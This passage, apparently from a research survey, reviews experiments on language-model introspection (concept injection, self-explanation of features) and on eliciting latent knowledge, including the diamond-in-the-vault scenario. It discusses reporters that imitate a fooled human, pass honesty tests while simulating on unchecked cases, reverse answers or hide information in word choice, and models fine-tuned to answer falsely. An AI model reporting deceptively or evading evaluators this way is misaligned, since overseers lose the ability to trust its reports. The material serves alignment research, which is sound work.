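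The gap also depends on how many examples the observer gets. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71% of its final score on one measure, while Qwen reached only 35% of its own. A gap that is modest after full training can be much wider when examples are scarce, which is when someone would most want to ask the model instead of studying it.

Li and colleagues found larger differences on two tasks about cause and effect, this time with Qwen3-8B as the target and Llama-3.1-8B as the only outside explainer. In one task, they replaced part of the target's hidden states for a sentence about Paris with the corresponding part for a sentence about Rome. Each explainer had to predict whether the output would change and, if so, to what. Qwen's predictions about itself were exactly right 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama's predictions about Qwen.

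In the other task, the target read a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: B", and the explainer had to predict what the target would answer without the hint. Qwen scored 83.4% and Llama 58.1%. Qwen without the fine-tuning scored 8.9%, so prompting alone doesn't get such explanations from an ordinary model. Self-simulation could explain much of the trained model's success, because Qwen can answer the question while disregarding the hint, whereas Llama has to predict another model's answers, including its mistakes.

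### When the explainer only needs the text

An explainer can also give good answers without using the target's internals. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examines verbalizers, language models that receive another model's hidden states and answer questions about them. In a common benchmark, the target reads text about a subject, such as the United States, and the verbalizer has to name a related fact, such as the country's currency.

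The researchers gave an ordinary copy of the model the same questions and the original text, but no hidden states. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the copy and the better of two verbalization methods were each right 64% of the time. With Ministral-8B-Instruct, the copy scored 68% and the verbalizer 61%. An observer with the prompt therefore loses nothing by not seeing the hidden states, and the benchmark can't reveal a gap in the verbalizer's favour.

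To test whether a verbalizer's answers come from the target model or from the verbalizer's own training, the researchers invented people with made-up countries, foods and games. They fine-tuned a target on biographies of these people and had a verbalizer without that training read the target's hidden states. The verbalizer never answered correctly. They then trained the verbalizer, but not the target, on the biographies. The target's hidden states could not have contained the answers, yet the verbalizer gave them 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute, so these answers came from its own training.

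The reversed test is more convincing. A score of zero might mean that the verbalizer failed to read the invented facts, or that the hidden states it received barely contained them. In a later version with at most ten possible answers per attribute, a linear probe trained on the target's hidden states was right only 18% to 38% of the time, so the hidden states may have contained little information about the facts.

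Li and colleagues' feature task is less exposed to this problem. The explainer receives no text from the target, and the right answer depends on what activates a vector in that particular model, so knowing a fact such as the currency of the United States doesn't help.

### Reporting a planted state

Another way to keep the answer out of the text is to put it in the model's hidden states, which Lindsey calls concept injection. The experimenter records the model's hidden states on a prompt that involves some concept, such as text in capital letters, and subtracts those recorded on a neutral prompt. The difference is a vector that represents the concept. The experimenter then tells the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into it, asks whether it notices one, and adds the vector to its hidden states on only some trials.

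Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes replied that it noticed an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4 gave this kind of report about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the best layer and injection strength.

The prompt is the same with and without an injection, so an observer who sees only the prompt has no information about which trials contain one. The gap between the model and this observer therefore equals the information in the model's reports. Suppose half of the trials contain an injection, and the model reports one on 20% of those trials and never on the others. A "yes" makes an injection certain, but a "no" only lowers its probability from 50% to 44%. The reports contain 0.11 bits of usable information, out of a possible 1 bit.

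An observer who has the weights and can record the hidden states would do far better, because they could compute what those states would have been without the planted vector, subtract, and recover the vector exactly. Lindsey's result therefore shows an advantage only over people who can read the prompt but can't inspect the model.

Lindsey also tried a less direct test, in which he made the model appear to have answered "bread" where the word didn't fit. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. When he injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier hidden states, it instead accepted the word as intended. The injection changed what the model said about its past intentions, although nobody had asked it to look for injected thoughts.

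### Detecting without identifying

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment on two of the largest open models, with 821 concepts. Neither model reported an injection in the 80 trials that had none. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B detected 3.6% to 53.9% of injections and Llama-3.1-405B detected 4.3% to 31.7%. These rates exclude garbled and off-topic replies. By the same calculation as before, the reports at Qwen's best layer would contain about 0.34 bits.

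Naming the concept was much harder. Neither model named it correctly more than 14% of the time at any layer. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The other wrong guesses also tended to be common, concrete, pleasant words, regardless of which concept the researchers had injected. If the models could partly identify the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it.

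Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. Their simpler explanation for the correct names is that adding the vector for bread makes a model more likely to talk about bread. Two further experiments support this. When they put the concept word into the model's earlier reply, correct naming improved by up to 17.7 percentage points but detection by no more than 11.4. When they stopped the injection before the model began to answer, correct naming fell sharply.

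The distinction matters for measuring a gap, because whether there was an injection and which concept was injected are different facts. A correct name informs the listener however the model arrived at it. But if the injection simply makes the model mention bread, an observer who can run the altered model could ask it for a story and see bread turn up. The model's remaining advantage is that it can answer in a word or two, while the observer needs several sentences of output.

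The detection result also needs qualification. At many layers, injection made Qwen as likely to report an injected thought in another model as in itself. Even at one of the better layers, on 29% of trials it reported that it felt as though it had hands, and on 16.3% of coherent trials it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injected thoughts more often than either of these, so Lederman and Mahowald think that some of the detection is real.

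### An injected thought or a strange prompt?

If models detect only that something is unusual, they should also react to an unusual prompt. Singh and colleagues tested this by adding what they call a gaslight condition, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with some concept and that everything it wants to say relates to that concept. They did not directly alter the hidden states in this condition.

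When Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B could answer only "injection" or "no injection", they detected real injections with few false alarms, much as Claude had. But they also frequently reported an injection when someone had manipulated the prompt to gaslight them. Singh and colleagues then added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text. With all three answers available, Llama did little better than chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention".

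The gaslighting is visible in the prompt, so an outside reader can identify every gaslight trial but can't tell injections from ordinary trials. If the three conditions are equally common, the reader gets 0.92 of the 1.58 bits available. A model that answers at chance provides none, so its reported gap is about −0.92 bits. Its reports might still add information to the prompt by separating injections from ordinary trials, as they did when there were only two answers. A researcher would need the conditional form of the gap to detect this.

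Singh and colleagues expect that training could teach models to make the distinction. They cite a version of Qwen2.5-32B that other researchers had fine-tuned to detect injections, which detected 95.5% of them with no false alarms.

The experiments that the same researchers re-examined with input-only probes had a more basic problem, because an observer could do those tasks from the words alone. In the task about the strength of learned beliefs, the probe beat Gemma-3-27B 57% to 48%, a wider margin than it had over Llama. Concept injection avoids this problem because the words don't reveal the injection, but we don't know what the model is detecting.

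### Controlling a hidden state

A model might also show access to its hidden states by changing them. An earlier study by Li Ji-An and colleagues reported such control, but one version let the model write a new sentence. The model could then produce hidden states that a morality probe scores as good just by writing a kind sentence. Aoki and colleagues avoided this problem by having the model repeat one sentence while it tried to raise its probe score.

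They rewarded one direction of the probe in some sessions, rewarded the opposite direction in others, and gave random scores in a third group. In the sentiment sessions they describe in most detail, the probe's reading drifted upwards however they scored it. Someone who looked only at the final reading in a random-score session might have mistaken the drift for control.

The better measure is the difference between the two opposite rewards. It was statistically significant in the right direction in 45 of 120 settings, more than chance would produce. But 24 of the 45 came from the sentiment dataset, and Qwen3-8B accounted for 19. Every effect was small, less than half a standard deviation for the probe readings. Aoki and colleagues say that success would have demonstrated privileged control, but failure doesn't rule it out.

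Lindsey got a clearer effect by telling models what to think about. While writing an unrelated sentence, models told to think about aquariums represented them more strongly than models told not to. The target is in the prompt, so an observer could predict which way the hidden states would move. The experiment shows that instructions can change hidden states without changing the text, but a model can follow those instructions without discovering anything about itself.

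### Would a gap show that a model represents its own states?

Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in a strong sense requires second-order computation as well as a genuine gap. The report must come from a representation *about* another of the model's states. "Paris is the capital of France" is first-order content, while "I was guessing when I said Paris" is second-order. They compare this with reflection in programming. Every program uses values in memory, but a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

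A computation doesn't count as introspection just because it takes hidden states as input, since every layer of a language model does that. A model that classifies a review as positive uses its own hidden states, but nobody would call this introspection.

On this view, a model has an advantage in explaining its own internals because its layers already work with its own kind of hidden state, while another model has to learn to translate it. The evidence fits this well. Aligning the 70B model beforehand removed about 83% of the target's lead on features, and sibling models that needed no translation had no disadvantage. Singh and colleagues attribute the advantage to architecture, though what a model learned in training probably matters as much as its design. Asking a model with the same design but a separate training run to explain the target's vectors would help distinguish the two.

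The gap is real despite the objection. If a copy of the target model explains the target's features more accurately than a different model does, or learns to explain them from fewer examples, a researcher has good reason to use the copy. But given the objection, we can't conclude that a model has a special faculty for observing its own hidden states just because it explains them best.

Self-simulation is a similar case. A model asked for the second letter of its answer can work out "Fuji" and read off the "u" without representing itself as the one answering. Letting the observer run the target model removes this advantage on short answers, but any remaining gap might still not be second-order.

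The definition can't settle that last question, because the gap depends only on the facts, the reports, the observer's evidence and the two families of predictors. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of a hidden state passes some threshold. If injections always make hidden states larger, this rule gives the same reports as a model that truly monitors itself, so the two have the same gap.

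Lindsey has a similar requirement, which he calls metacognitive representation, and says his experiments don't demonstrate it directly. His indirect evidence is that the model answers a yes-or-no question about whether it notices an unexpected thought. A planted urge to say "bread" doesn't by itself produce the word "yes", so some further step must turn the planted state into a report that something is there. But the threshold rule also takes a further step without representing anything about thoughts.

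To test whether the size of the hidden state explains the gap, Singh and colleagues suggest finding large hidden states without an injection, and injections that leave the size normal. If all four combinations of size and injection are equally common, the threshold rule's reports contain 0 bits about injections, while a real monitor's could still contain up to 1 bit. A gap that disappears on these cases was due to size, while one that remains has some other cause, possibly another cue. The gaslight condition works in the same way, with a strange prompt as the false cue. But a model that fails it could still have second-order representations, since it could represent a thought without representing where it came from.

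Evidence from inside the model would help more. Singh and colleagues would look for a feature that responds to many kinds of abnormal processing and that the model also uses for other purposes, such as hedging an answer or correcting itself. If they found one, they would have reason to say that it gives the model information about its own processing, beyond triggering a particular sentence.

A model can also appear to monitor itself when it is only recalling a stored fact. In Dillon Plunkett's experiment with imaginary buyers, further training on accurate self-reports raised the correlation between the models' stated and actual weights from about 0.5 to about 0.75. It also improved their reports about preferences that the researchers hadn't trained into them. The models may have been examining how they decide, or they may have been recalling facts about themselves learned when their preferences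 formed. Either would give them the same advantage over an observer who sees only the question.

On the transparency view in philosophy, self-knowledge does not need second-order representations. You find out whether you believe it will rain by thinking about the weather, not by inspecting your beliefs. A model that predicts its answer by working out the answer does something similar. Singh and colleagues acknowledge such views and criticize the stronger claim that models have a dedicated capacity to inspect their hidden states. The experiments that found a positive gap are compatible with either account.

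## What does the definition imply for eliciting latent knowledge?

People ask models about the world more often than about the models themselves. When a model knows more than they do, they can't check its answers, so they need another reason to think it is reporting what it has worked out and not what they would have concluded anyway. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how developers could train a model to report what it has worked out. Usable information is relevant because a report that only repeats the observer's own conclusion gives the observer nothing new.

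### The diamond in the vault

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the AI is a predictor, a model that predicts what the camera will show next from the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions. People rate the predicted footage, and the AI carries out the actions whose results look best. Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people have to judge them by the predicted footage. A plan that lets a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or hang a picture of the room in front of the camera, can look as good as one that keeps the diamond safe.

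The predictor has to account for the trick to predict such footage accurately. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, a second output that draws on the same internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The developers train the reporter on simple scenarios where people can be sure what happened, and hope it will also answer honestly about complicated ones.

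The training could produce a direct translator, which converts what the predictor has computed into human terms. For example, the predictor might represent what is at each point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack". A direct translator would find the diamond among those points and describe its location in the person's terms.

But training could also produce a human simulator, which takes only the footage and actions from the predictor and works out what a person who saw them would believe. If a thief has hung up the picture and taken the diamond, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

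In the simple scenarios, the people who supply the training answers are right, so both reporters answer every question correctly and have the same loss. If those people sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss, because it makes the same mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues tried to favour the direct translator by penalising features of a reporter's computation, such as how long it takes. A human simulator has to reason through a person's picture of the world to answer even one question, while a direct translator can reuse the predictor's results. But translation may take longer as the predictor grows, while the time needed to simulate a person need not grow, so the penalty could favour the simulator. They wanted a method that works whatever the predictor is like inside, so they rejected a penalty if they found one plausible counterexample, and they found at least a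 tentative counterexample to each penalty they tried.

### What is true and what the model believes

Let $Z$ be whether the diamond is in the vault, and let $B$ be what the model believes about $Z$. Only $B$ is a fact about the model. The model has privileged access to its own belief if it reports $B$ better than an observer can infer it. If it reports $Z$ better than the observer does, it may just have more information about the diamond, as a guard standing next to it would.

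A direct translator reports $B$, which may be false. *Is ELK enough?* describes plausible cases where a plan contains all the information needed to find the diamond, but a direct translator for a reasonable kind of predictor would answer "yes" no matter where the diamond was.

Researchers who look for latent knowledge in hidden states usually train their probes on labels for $Z$, because those are the labels they have. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes the aim as finding patterns in a network's activations that track the true state of the world, and describes what its probes find as the model's knowledge. Patterns that track the truth often match what the model believes, but a probe trained on the truth can also recover something the model doesn't believe.

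Suppose that 10% of the footage is foggy, that the predictor is always wrong about the diamond in fog and always right otherwise, and that its hidden states record whether there is fog. A probe that can combine the two signals will learn to reverse the predictor's belief in foggy cases. It will then always be right about the diamond but wrong about the predictor's belief 10% of the time. This probe would suit someone who wants to know about the diamond, but someone using it to check whether the predictor's reports were honest would mistake the predictor's errors in fog for lies.

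Labels for $B$ are harder to get. Christiano and colleagues list signs that a model has knowledge, though they don't define it. One sign is that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks $Z$ and lowers the model's loss. For example, if the predictor correctly forecasts that the thief's picture will tear an hour later and reveal an empty pedestal, it has used the fact that the diamond is gone, whatever its reporter outputs.

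### Honest answers and true answers

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the distinction between $Z$ and $B$ using causal influence diagrams, which are networks of variables with arrows from causes to effects. The variables represent features of the environment, an agent's decisions, and its rewards. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent observes the variable before deciding.

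One diagram, $\mathcal{M}^*$, describes how the world really works, and another, $\mathcal{M}^A$, describes how the agent believes it works. An answer $z$ to a question about $Z$ is truthful if $Z = z$. It is honest if no other answer is more probable by the agent's own lights, given what it has observed, which we can write as $o$:

$$\Pr_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Z = z\mid o) \;\ge\; \Pr_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Z = \hat z\mid o)\quad\text{for every } \hat z$$

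Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who relies on linesmen to call offside. If the linesmen are right 99% of the time, a referee who trusts them will occasionally make an honest call that isn't true. Another referee overrules a correct report because he wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes. That call is also honest, but the error comes from his belief about the linesmen, not from missing information.

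Honest and truthful answers coincide when the agent has both enough information and a good enough model of the world. Suppose its observations settle the answer, so that $\mathcal{M}^*$ gives the truth a probability of 1. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt had earlier proved that an agent that responds almost optimally to every change in its environment must have a nearly accurate causal model of it. Once the model is accurate enough to give the truth a probability above 50%, the agent's best guess is always right. Labels for $Z$ are then also labels for $B$, which is the best case for training probes on the truth.

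### Two theorems about simulators

Friedl and colleagues then add an evaluator that rewards the agent for giving the answer the evaluator thinks is true. They call an agent that always gives this answer an evaluation simulator. This is a more general name for the human simulator, since the evaluator may be a program.

Their first theorem concerns evaluators who make learnable mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. For example, an agent might learn that the evaluator never notices a picture in front of the camera. Agents are rewarded for matching the verdict, so every agent that does as well as possible gives the answer it expects from the evaluator, even when it believes something else. Random mistakes needn't have this effect, because the agent can't predict them.

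Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, built a small version of this situation. A language model had to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. The evaluator also rewarded it for accepting wrong answers, sometimes more than for rejecting them. Each training prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was, and the test prompts described an evaluator who wasn't suggestible at all. The false-positive rate averaged 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for training without the descriptions, although three of the nine training runs failed to learn the distinction. The model is still a simulator, but of a better evaluator, so this method gives the truth only if the model can extrapolate to an evaluator that wasn't in its training.

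The second theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. Friedl and colleagues compare two rules, one that rewards the best guess about the truth and one that rewards agreement with the evaluator. In training, the same answers are optimal under both rules. An agent that always aims for agreement therefore does perfectly in training, but gives the evaluator's wrong answers in situations where the evaluator is mistaken. If the training method doesn't favor some of the agents that do perfectly over others, it may produce this one.

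"Indifferent" means that, for all the developers know, the method might produce either agent. The theorem depends largely on this assumption. It shows that perfect feedback doesn't guarantee honesty, but it doesn't estimate how often real training produces a simulator. It also doesn't rule out methods that look inside the agent, such as the penalties that Christiano and colleagues tried, as long as those methods favour honest agents.

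The theorem about learnable mistakes also requires that the agent makes a single decision, that its answer doesn't change the facts in question, and that the best policy depends on what the world is like. Even then, the result holds only for "almost all" diagrams. Throughout, the paper also assumes that the agent and its questioners share a set of variables and that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes.

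### The advantage that the diagrams leave out

Friedl and colleagues mention in a footnote that an AI might know more than its questioners because it has more computing power. They set this possibility aside and assume that every agent makes the best use of its model of the world. Their diagrams can represent an AI that sees more than a person or has a better model. In one example, a drone and its operator receive the same points from a laser scanner, but the operator can't interpret them. The diagrams can't represent two agents that have the same observations and model when one reasons further than the other.

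The predictor in the vault computes its hidden states from footage and actions that people can also see, but no person could do that computation, so the hidden states may still add a lot of usable information. Measuring usable information doesn't distinguish between an observer who lacks computing power and one who has a poor model of the world, because either limits the family of predictors the observer can use.

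### A test for simulation

Let $E$ be the observer's evidence (the footage and the actions), $R$ the reporter's answer, and $\mathcal{W}$, as before, the observer's family of predictors. The conditional usable information $I_{\mathcal{W}}(R\to Z\mid E)$ is how much the answer lowers the observer's loss.

A human simulator computes its answer from the observer's evidence, so $R = g(E)$ for some function $g$. Take any predictor $f$ that uses both the evidence and the answer. An observer who can compute $g$ doesn't need the reporter, because $f(E, g(E))$ gives the same forecast from the evidence alone. If $\mathcal{W}$ contains this combined predictor for every $f$, then

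$$H_{\mathcal{W}}(Z\mid E) \le H_{\mathcal{W}}(Z\mid E,R)$$

and the answer adds nothing. Conditional usable information can't be negative, so its value is exactly zero. A positive value therefore rules out pure simulation by any means in $\mathcal{W}$, at least on the cases measured.

*REV* (2022) uses the same measure to test written explanations of a label. An explanation can contain a lot of information about the label just by restating the question and the answer. *REV* therefore conditions on a vacuous explanation that does only this, and counts only the information that the real explanation adds.

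Conditioning matters because a human simulator can be very informative on its own. If people are usually right about the diamond, so is a reporter that imitates them. The reported information about $Z$ would then be high, but it would fall to zero once the observer's evidence was taken as the baseline. By contrast, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that conditioning on sentiment removed little of the information in the offensive words in a dataset of offensive messages. The words held 0.490 usable bits about how people had labelled a message, and 0.482 of these remained when the predictor already had the message's sentiment.

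To see the test at work, suppose that the predicted footage always shows the diamond in place, but that a thief has taken it in 20% of cases. The observer can't tell which. Without a report, the lowest loss is 0.722 bits per case, so no reporter can add more than that. The predictor recognises three quarters of the thefts and raises no false alarms. Four possible reporters would score as follows:

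| Reporter | When it answers "no" | Bits added |
|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | Never | 0 |
| Direct translator | When the predictor believes the diamond is gone | 0.448 |
| Partial simulator | Only for one familiar trick, a quarter of all thefts | 0.124 |
| Reversed translator | When the predictor believes the diamond is safe | 0.448 |

The direct translator falls short of 0.722 bits because the predictor misses some thefts. If the labels were for $B$ instead of $Z$, and the observer had no information about which thefts the predictor detects, the translator would provide all 0.610 bits available. A low score for $Z$ can therefore mean that the reporter is withholding information the predictor has, or that the predictor never had the information.

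The partial simulator passes the test even though it imitates a fooled human in three quarters of the thefts. The reversed translator does as well as the honest one, because the test detects information the observer can't get alone, even if the report is dishonest. Scoring a listener who takes each answer literally would expose the reversed translator, but that listener would still do better with the partial simulator's reports than with none.

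### A simulator that reasons better than the observer

The result also depends on how capable the observer is. Christiano and colleagues consider a trusted person who operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then records what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and uses number 9. An observer who checks for numbers 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer will also miss the theft, so its answer will contradict the operator's label.

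A reporter could instead imitate an ideal observer who checks all hundred weaknesses. It would catch the operator's trick and get a positive score against an ordinary observer. But it would still reason only with human ideas, so it would miss an attack that relied on a property of transistors that no person understood. The direct translator would report that attack if the predictor had recognised it. Friedl and colleagues' footnote leaves out this kind of case, in which the ideal observer has no new information or model and only reasons more thoroughly.

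A positive score rules out imitation of the ideal observer only if $\mathcal{W}$ includes that observer. A researcher could give the observer more time, a team of experts or an AI assistant, but each addition makes it harder for an honest reporter to add any information. If $\mathcal{W}$ includes a copy of the predictor and a way to translate its hidden states, even the direct translator scores zero. A positive score therefore rules out imitation only of the observers in $\mathcal{W}$, and a researcher has to argue separately that those observers are strong enough.

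A poorly trained observer inflates this score, as it does the privileged-access gap. Even a pure simulator can score above zero if the observer could have learned to compute $g$ but didn't.

### When the evaluator is always right

An answer can't remove more uncertainty than the observer has:

$$0 \;\le\; I_{\mathcal{W}}(R\to Z\mid E) \;\le\; H_{\mathcal{W}}(Z\mid E)$$

If the observer can always work out with certainty where the diamond is, the right-hand side is zero. The direct translator, the human simulator and a reporter that flips coins then all add zero bits. Developers choose scenarios like this for training because people can supply correct answers in them.

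Friedl and colleagues' second theorem relies on the same fact. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, honest answers and simulated ones earn the same reward. Conditional usable information doesn't distinguish them either, since an observer who already has the right answer learns nothing from either reporter. The test can distinguish the reporters only when the evaluator is uncertain or wrong, and in those cases the evaluator can't provide the labels.

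Treating the evaluator's verdicts as $Z$ doesn't help when the evaluator is often fooled. An observer who can reproduce the evaluator's reasoning can predict every verdict from the evidence, so no reporter can add anything, and every reporter again scores zero.

There is a small exception, because Friedl and colleagues count an evaluator as making no mistakes if its verdict always matches the best guess available to the agent, even if neither is certain. Both might answer "safe" in two cases, although the agent gives a probability of 99% in one and 60% in the other. One-word answers would hide this difference, and the direct translator and the simulator would both score zero. A reporter that gave the agent's probabilities could score above zero, but Friedl and colleagues consider only agents that give a single answer.

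### Getting the answers by another route

The test needs an experimenter who knows where the diamond is without relying on the observer's evidence. The trusted operator is one way to arrange this. Another is to wait until the hidden variable becomes observable. Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with Neptune, whose existence astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle first saw it through a telescope in September 1846. Anyone who had recorded a reporter's answers before that sighting could have scored them afterwards. A third option is to build the case artificially. Researchers did this with the quirky models, which they trained to give wrong answers to questions whose right answers they already had.

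Some researchers have looked for tests that don't need such answers. *ELK prize results*, from Christiano and colleagues' Alignment Research Center, describes proposals from a contest the center held after their report. One proposal was to compare two situations with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where it is gone. A human simulator gives the same answer in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers vary. But a reporter could use the predictor's hidden state as a source of random numbers and choose any story that fits the footage, so its answers would vary without being informative. An experimenter who had the right answers would find that such a reporter adds nothing, unless the observer can decode how it makes its choices.

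Other contestants suggested rewarding a reporter if a second AI could use its answers for some task. The Alignment Research Center replied that a reporter could hide useful information in its choice of words even if its answers, read plainly, were false. The conditional test has the same weakness, since it counts any information that a predictor in $\mathcal{W}$ can extract from the report. Allowing only "yes" or "no" leaves little room for a hidden code, but a reporter can still reverse its answers.

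The experimenter has to withhold the right answers from the observer, or the observer will have no uncertainty left for a report to reduce. The experimenter also has to keep those answers out of the reporter's training. A reporter trained on the operator's labels can learn to imitate the operator, as the ideal observer in the earlier example does. Even if no reporter trains on the answers, developers who build many reporters and keep the highest-scoring one are selecting for whatever does well on those particular cases, so they would need fresh cases to test the reporter they kept.

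### Honesty outside the test

A reporter that passes the test on the withheld cases may still simulate an evaluator on other cases. The experimenter can score only the cases whose answers someone has found. Tricks that a human operator invented are a poor sample of tricks that depend on physics no human knows. A reporter might describe the human-invented tricks honestly and imitate a fooled human on the others without lowering its score.

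Training on the withheld answers would not solve this. It would add situations in which the feedback is correct, but the second theorem would still apply if the improved evaluator could make mistakes in others. Developers would need some reason beyond the score to expect honesty to carry over, such as evidence about how the reporter computes its answers.

The definition also assumes that the model and the observer can refer to the same fact. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. A model might predict social trends very well using principles that never refer to what individuals want or believe. Someone could ask it what a particular voter believes, but it might have no internal state that is its belief about that voter. Friedl and colleagues set such cases aside,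 and ask what an honest answer would be if the variable asked about matches nothing in the agent's model.

A predictor's hidden states can have usable information about $Z$ even when the predictor has no belief $B$ to report. For example, if a predictor tracks every atom in the vault but has never grouped them into objects, a powerful enough probe could do the grouping and work out whether one of the objects is a diamond. The reverse problem arises when the model has a concept that people lack. People can't ask about the concept or label examples of it, so they can't specify the fact they want to measure information about. Christiano and colleagues focus on plain questions, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and argue that honest answers to these may be enough to use AI safely.

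## Do hidden states hold more than the model's answers show?

A model might work something out and leave it out of its answers, as the partial simulator does with most of the thefts. To look for such information, researchers compare what a probe can read from a model's hidden states with what a listener can learn from its answers. The difference is the internal gap minus the reported gap:

$$G_{\text{internal}} - G_{\text{reported}} = I_{\mathcal{V}}(S\to Y) - I_{\mathcal{V}}(R\to Y)$$

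Both gaps include the observer's information, so it cancels when the gaps are compared. Information that a model doesn't report therefore isn't necessarily private. Ashuach and colleagues found that other models' hidden states usually predict a model's errors about as well as the model's own hidden states do, so an outsider may have the information even if the model never reports it.

In the story example, the model's one-word prediction left 0.253 bits unreported. But the model also computes a probability for each possible word. Suppose it gives its prediction a probability of 95% on half of the prompts and 65% on the other half, and both figures are accurate. It is still right 80% of the time, but a listener who sees the probabilities gets 0.390 bits instead of 0.278. The unreported information falls to 0.141 bits, although the model has not changed.

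The difference also depends on how many labelled examples the probe learned from, since a probe with enough labels can learn to compute the property on its own. Better questions or further training could get a model to output something it had computed and left out of its answers, but not something the probe had learned from its labels.

### Looking for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid labels altogether. They took yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and wrote each one out twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They then trained a linear probe to give a probability that each version was true, $p^+$ for "yes" and $p^-$ for "no", by minimizing

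$$L = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left[(p_i^+ + p_i^- - 1)^2 + \min(p_i^+,\,p_i^-)^2\right]$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term stops the probe from always giving 50%. To keep the probe from just detecting the last word, the researchers first subtracted the average hidden state of the "yes" versions from the hidden state of each "yes" version, and did the same for the "no" versions.

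Across five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, taken as whichever label had the higher probability, were right 62.8% of the time. But the models tended to favour one label, and adjusting their answers so that each label came up equally often raised their accuracy to 67.2%, which removed more than half of the probe's lead. One model, T5, accounted for most of the remaining 4 points, and the probe's average lead on the other four was under 2 points.

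Burns and colleagues also filled the prompt with wrong answers to see whether the models would imitate them. Most didn't, but the accuracy of a model called UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The wrong answers didn't reduce the probe's accuracy on UnifiedQA, which went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

Training used no labels, but the method doesn't determine which of the probe's two answers means "true". In the main evaluation, the researchers chose whichever reading gave higher accuracy on the test set. This choice can matter a lot, since other researchers later found that some probes with random weights also score well under the same rule.

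A larger problem is that arbitrary features, not just truth, can satisfy the two conditions, as *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) showed. For example, a probe could give the "yes" version a probability of 1 and the "no" version 0 whenever the question mentions an animal, and do the reverse for every other question. This probe would have zero loss without having learned anything about truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, but the next most prominent difference needn't reflect what the model knows.

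### Models trained to answer falsely

Experimenters can more easily tell whether a probe has found the truth if they know when the model will say something false. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 datasets to answer correctly when the name "Alice" was in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name was "Bob". In the addition dataset, for example, a model given Bob's name should accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high, as in 12 + 25 = 47.

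They trained linear probes on up to 4,000 of Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. On average, the best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUC between a probe trained to predict Bob's answers and one trained to predict the correct answers in Alice's prompts. In a stricter test, they trained the probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest, and the best method still recovered 75%.

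Burns and colleagues' method recovered 54% in the stricter test. It recovered only 15% when the researchers used it as its inventors intended, training it on all the prompts, including Bob's.

The supervised probes were trained with plenty of labels, but a linear probe is unlikely to have learned to add unless the hidden states already contained something like the result. The probes were also trained without any of Bob's prompts. So the models probably still computed the right answer while giving the wrong one.

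Whether this information was hidden depends on what counts as the model's answer. Anyone could get the right answer from the same model without a probe by replacing "Bob" with "Alice", so the information was hidden only from people who didn't know to change the name. The researchers also created the mismatch themselves, so their experiment shows that probes can find such information, but not how often ordinary models have it.

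### Ranking the answers a model might give

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for hidden knowledge in ordinary models and gave it a formal definition. They consider many possible answers to a question and use a scoring function $s$ to rank them. The model's knowledge of the answer, according to that function, is the share of pairs in which a correct answer $a$ scores higher than an incorrect one $\tilde a$:

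$$K(s) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbb{1}\left[s(a) > s(\tilde a)\right]$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of all such pairs, and the term in the sum is 1 when the correct answer wins and 0 otherwise. $K$ is like an AUC for a single question. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal function $T$, which can use hidden states, has a higher average $K$ than every external function, which can use only the probabilities the model gives to words:

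$$\bar K(T) > \max_{s\in\mathcal{S}^E}\bar K(s) + \Delta$$

$\mathcal{S}^E$ is the set of all external functions, and $\Delta$ is a margin to rule out chance differences.

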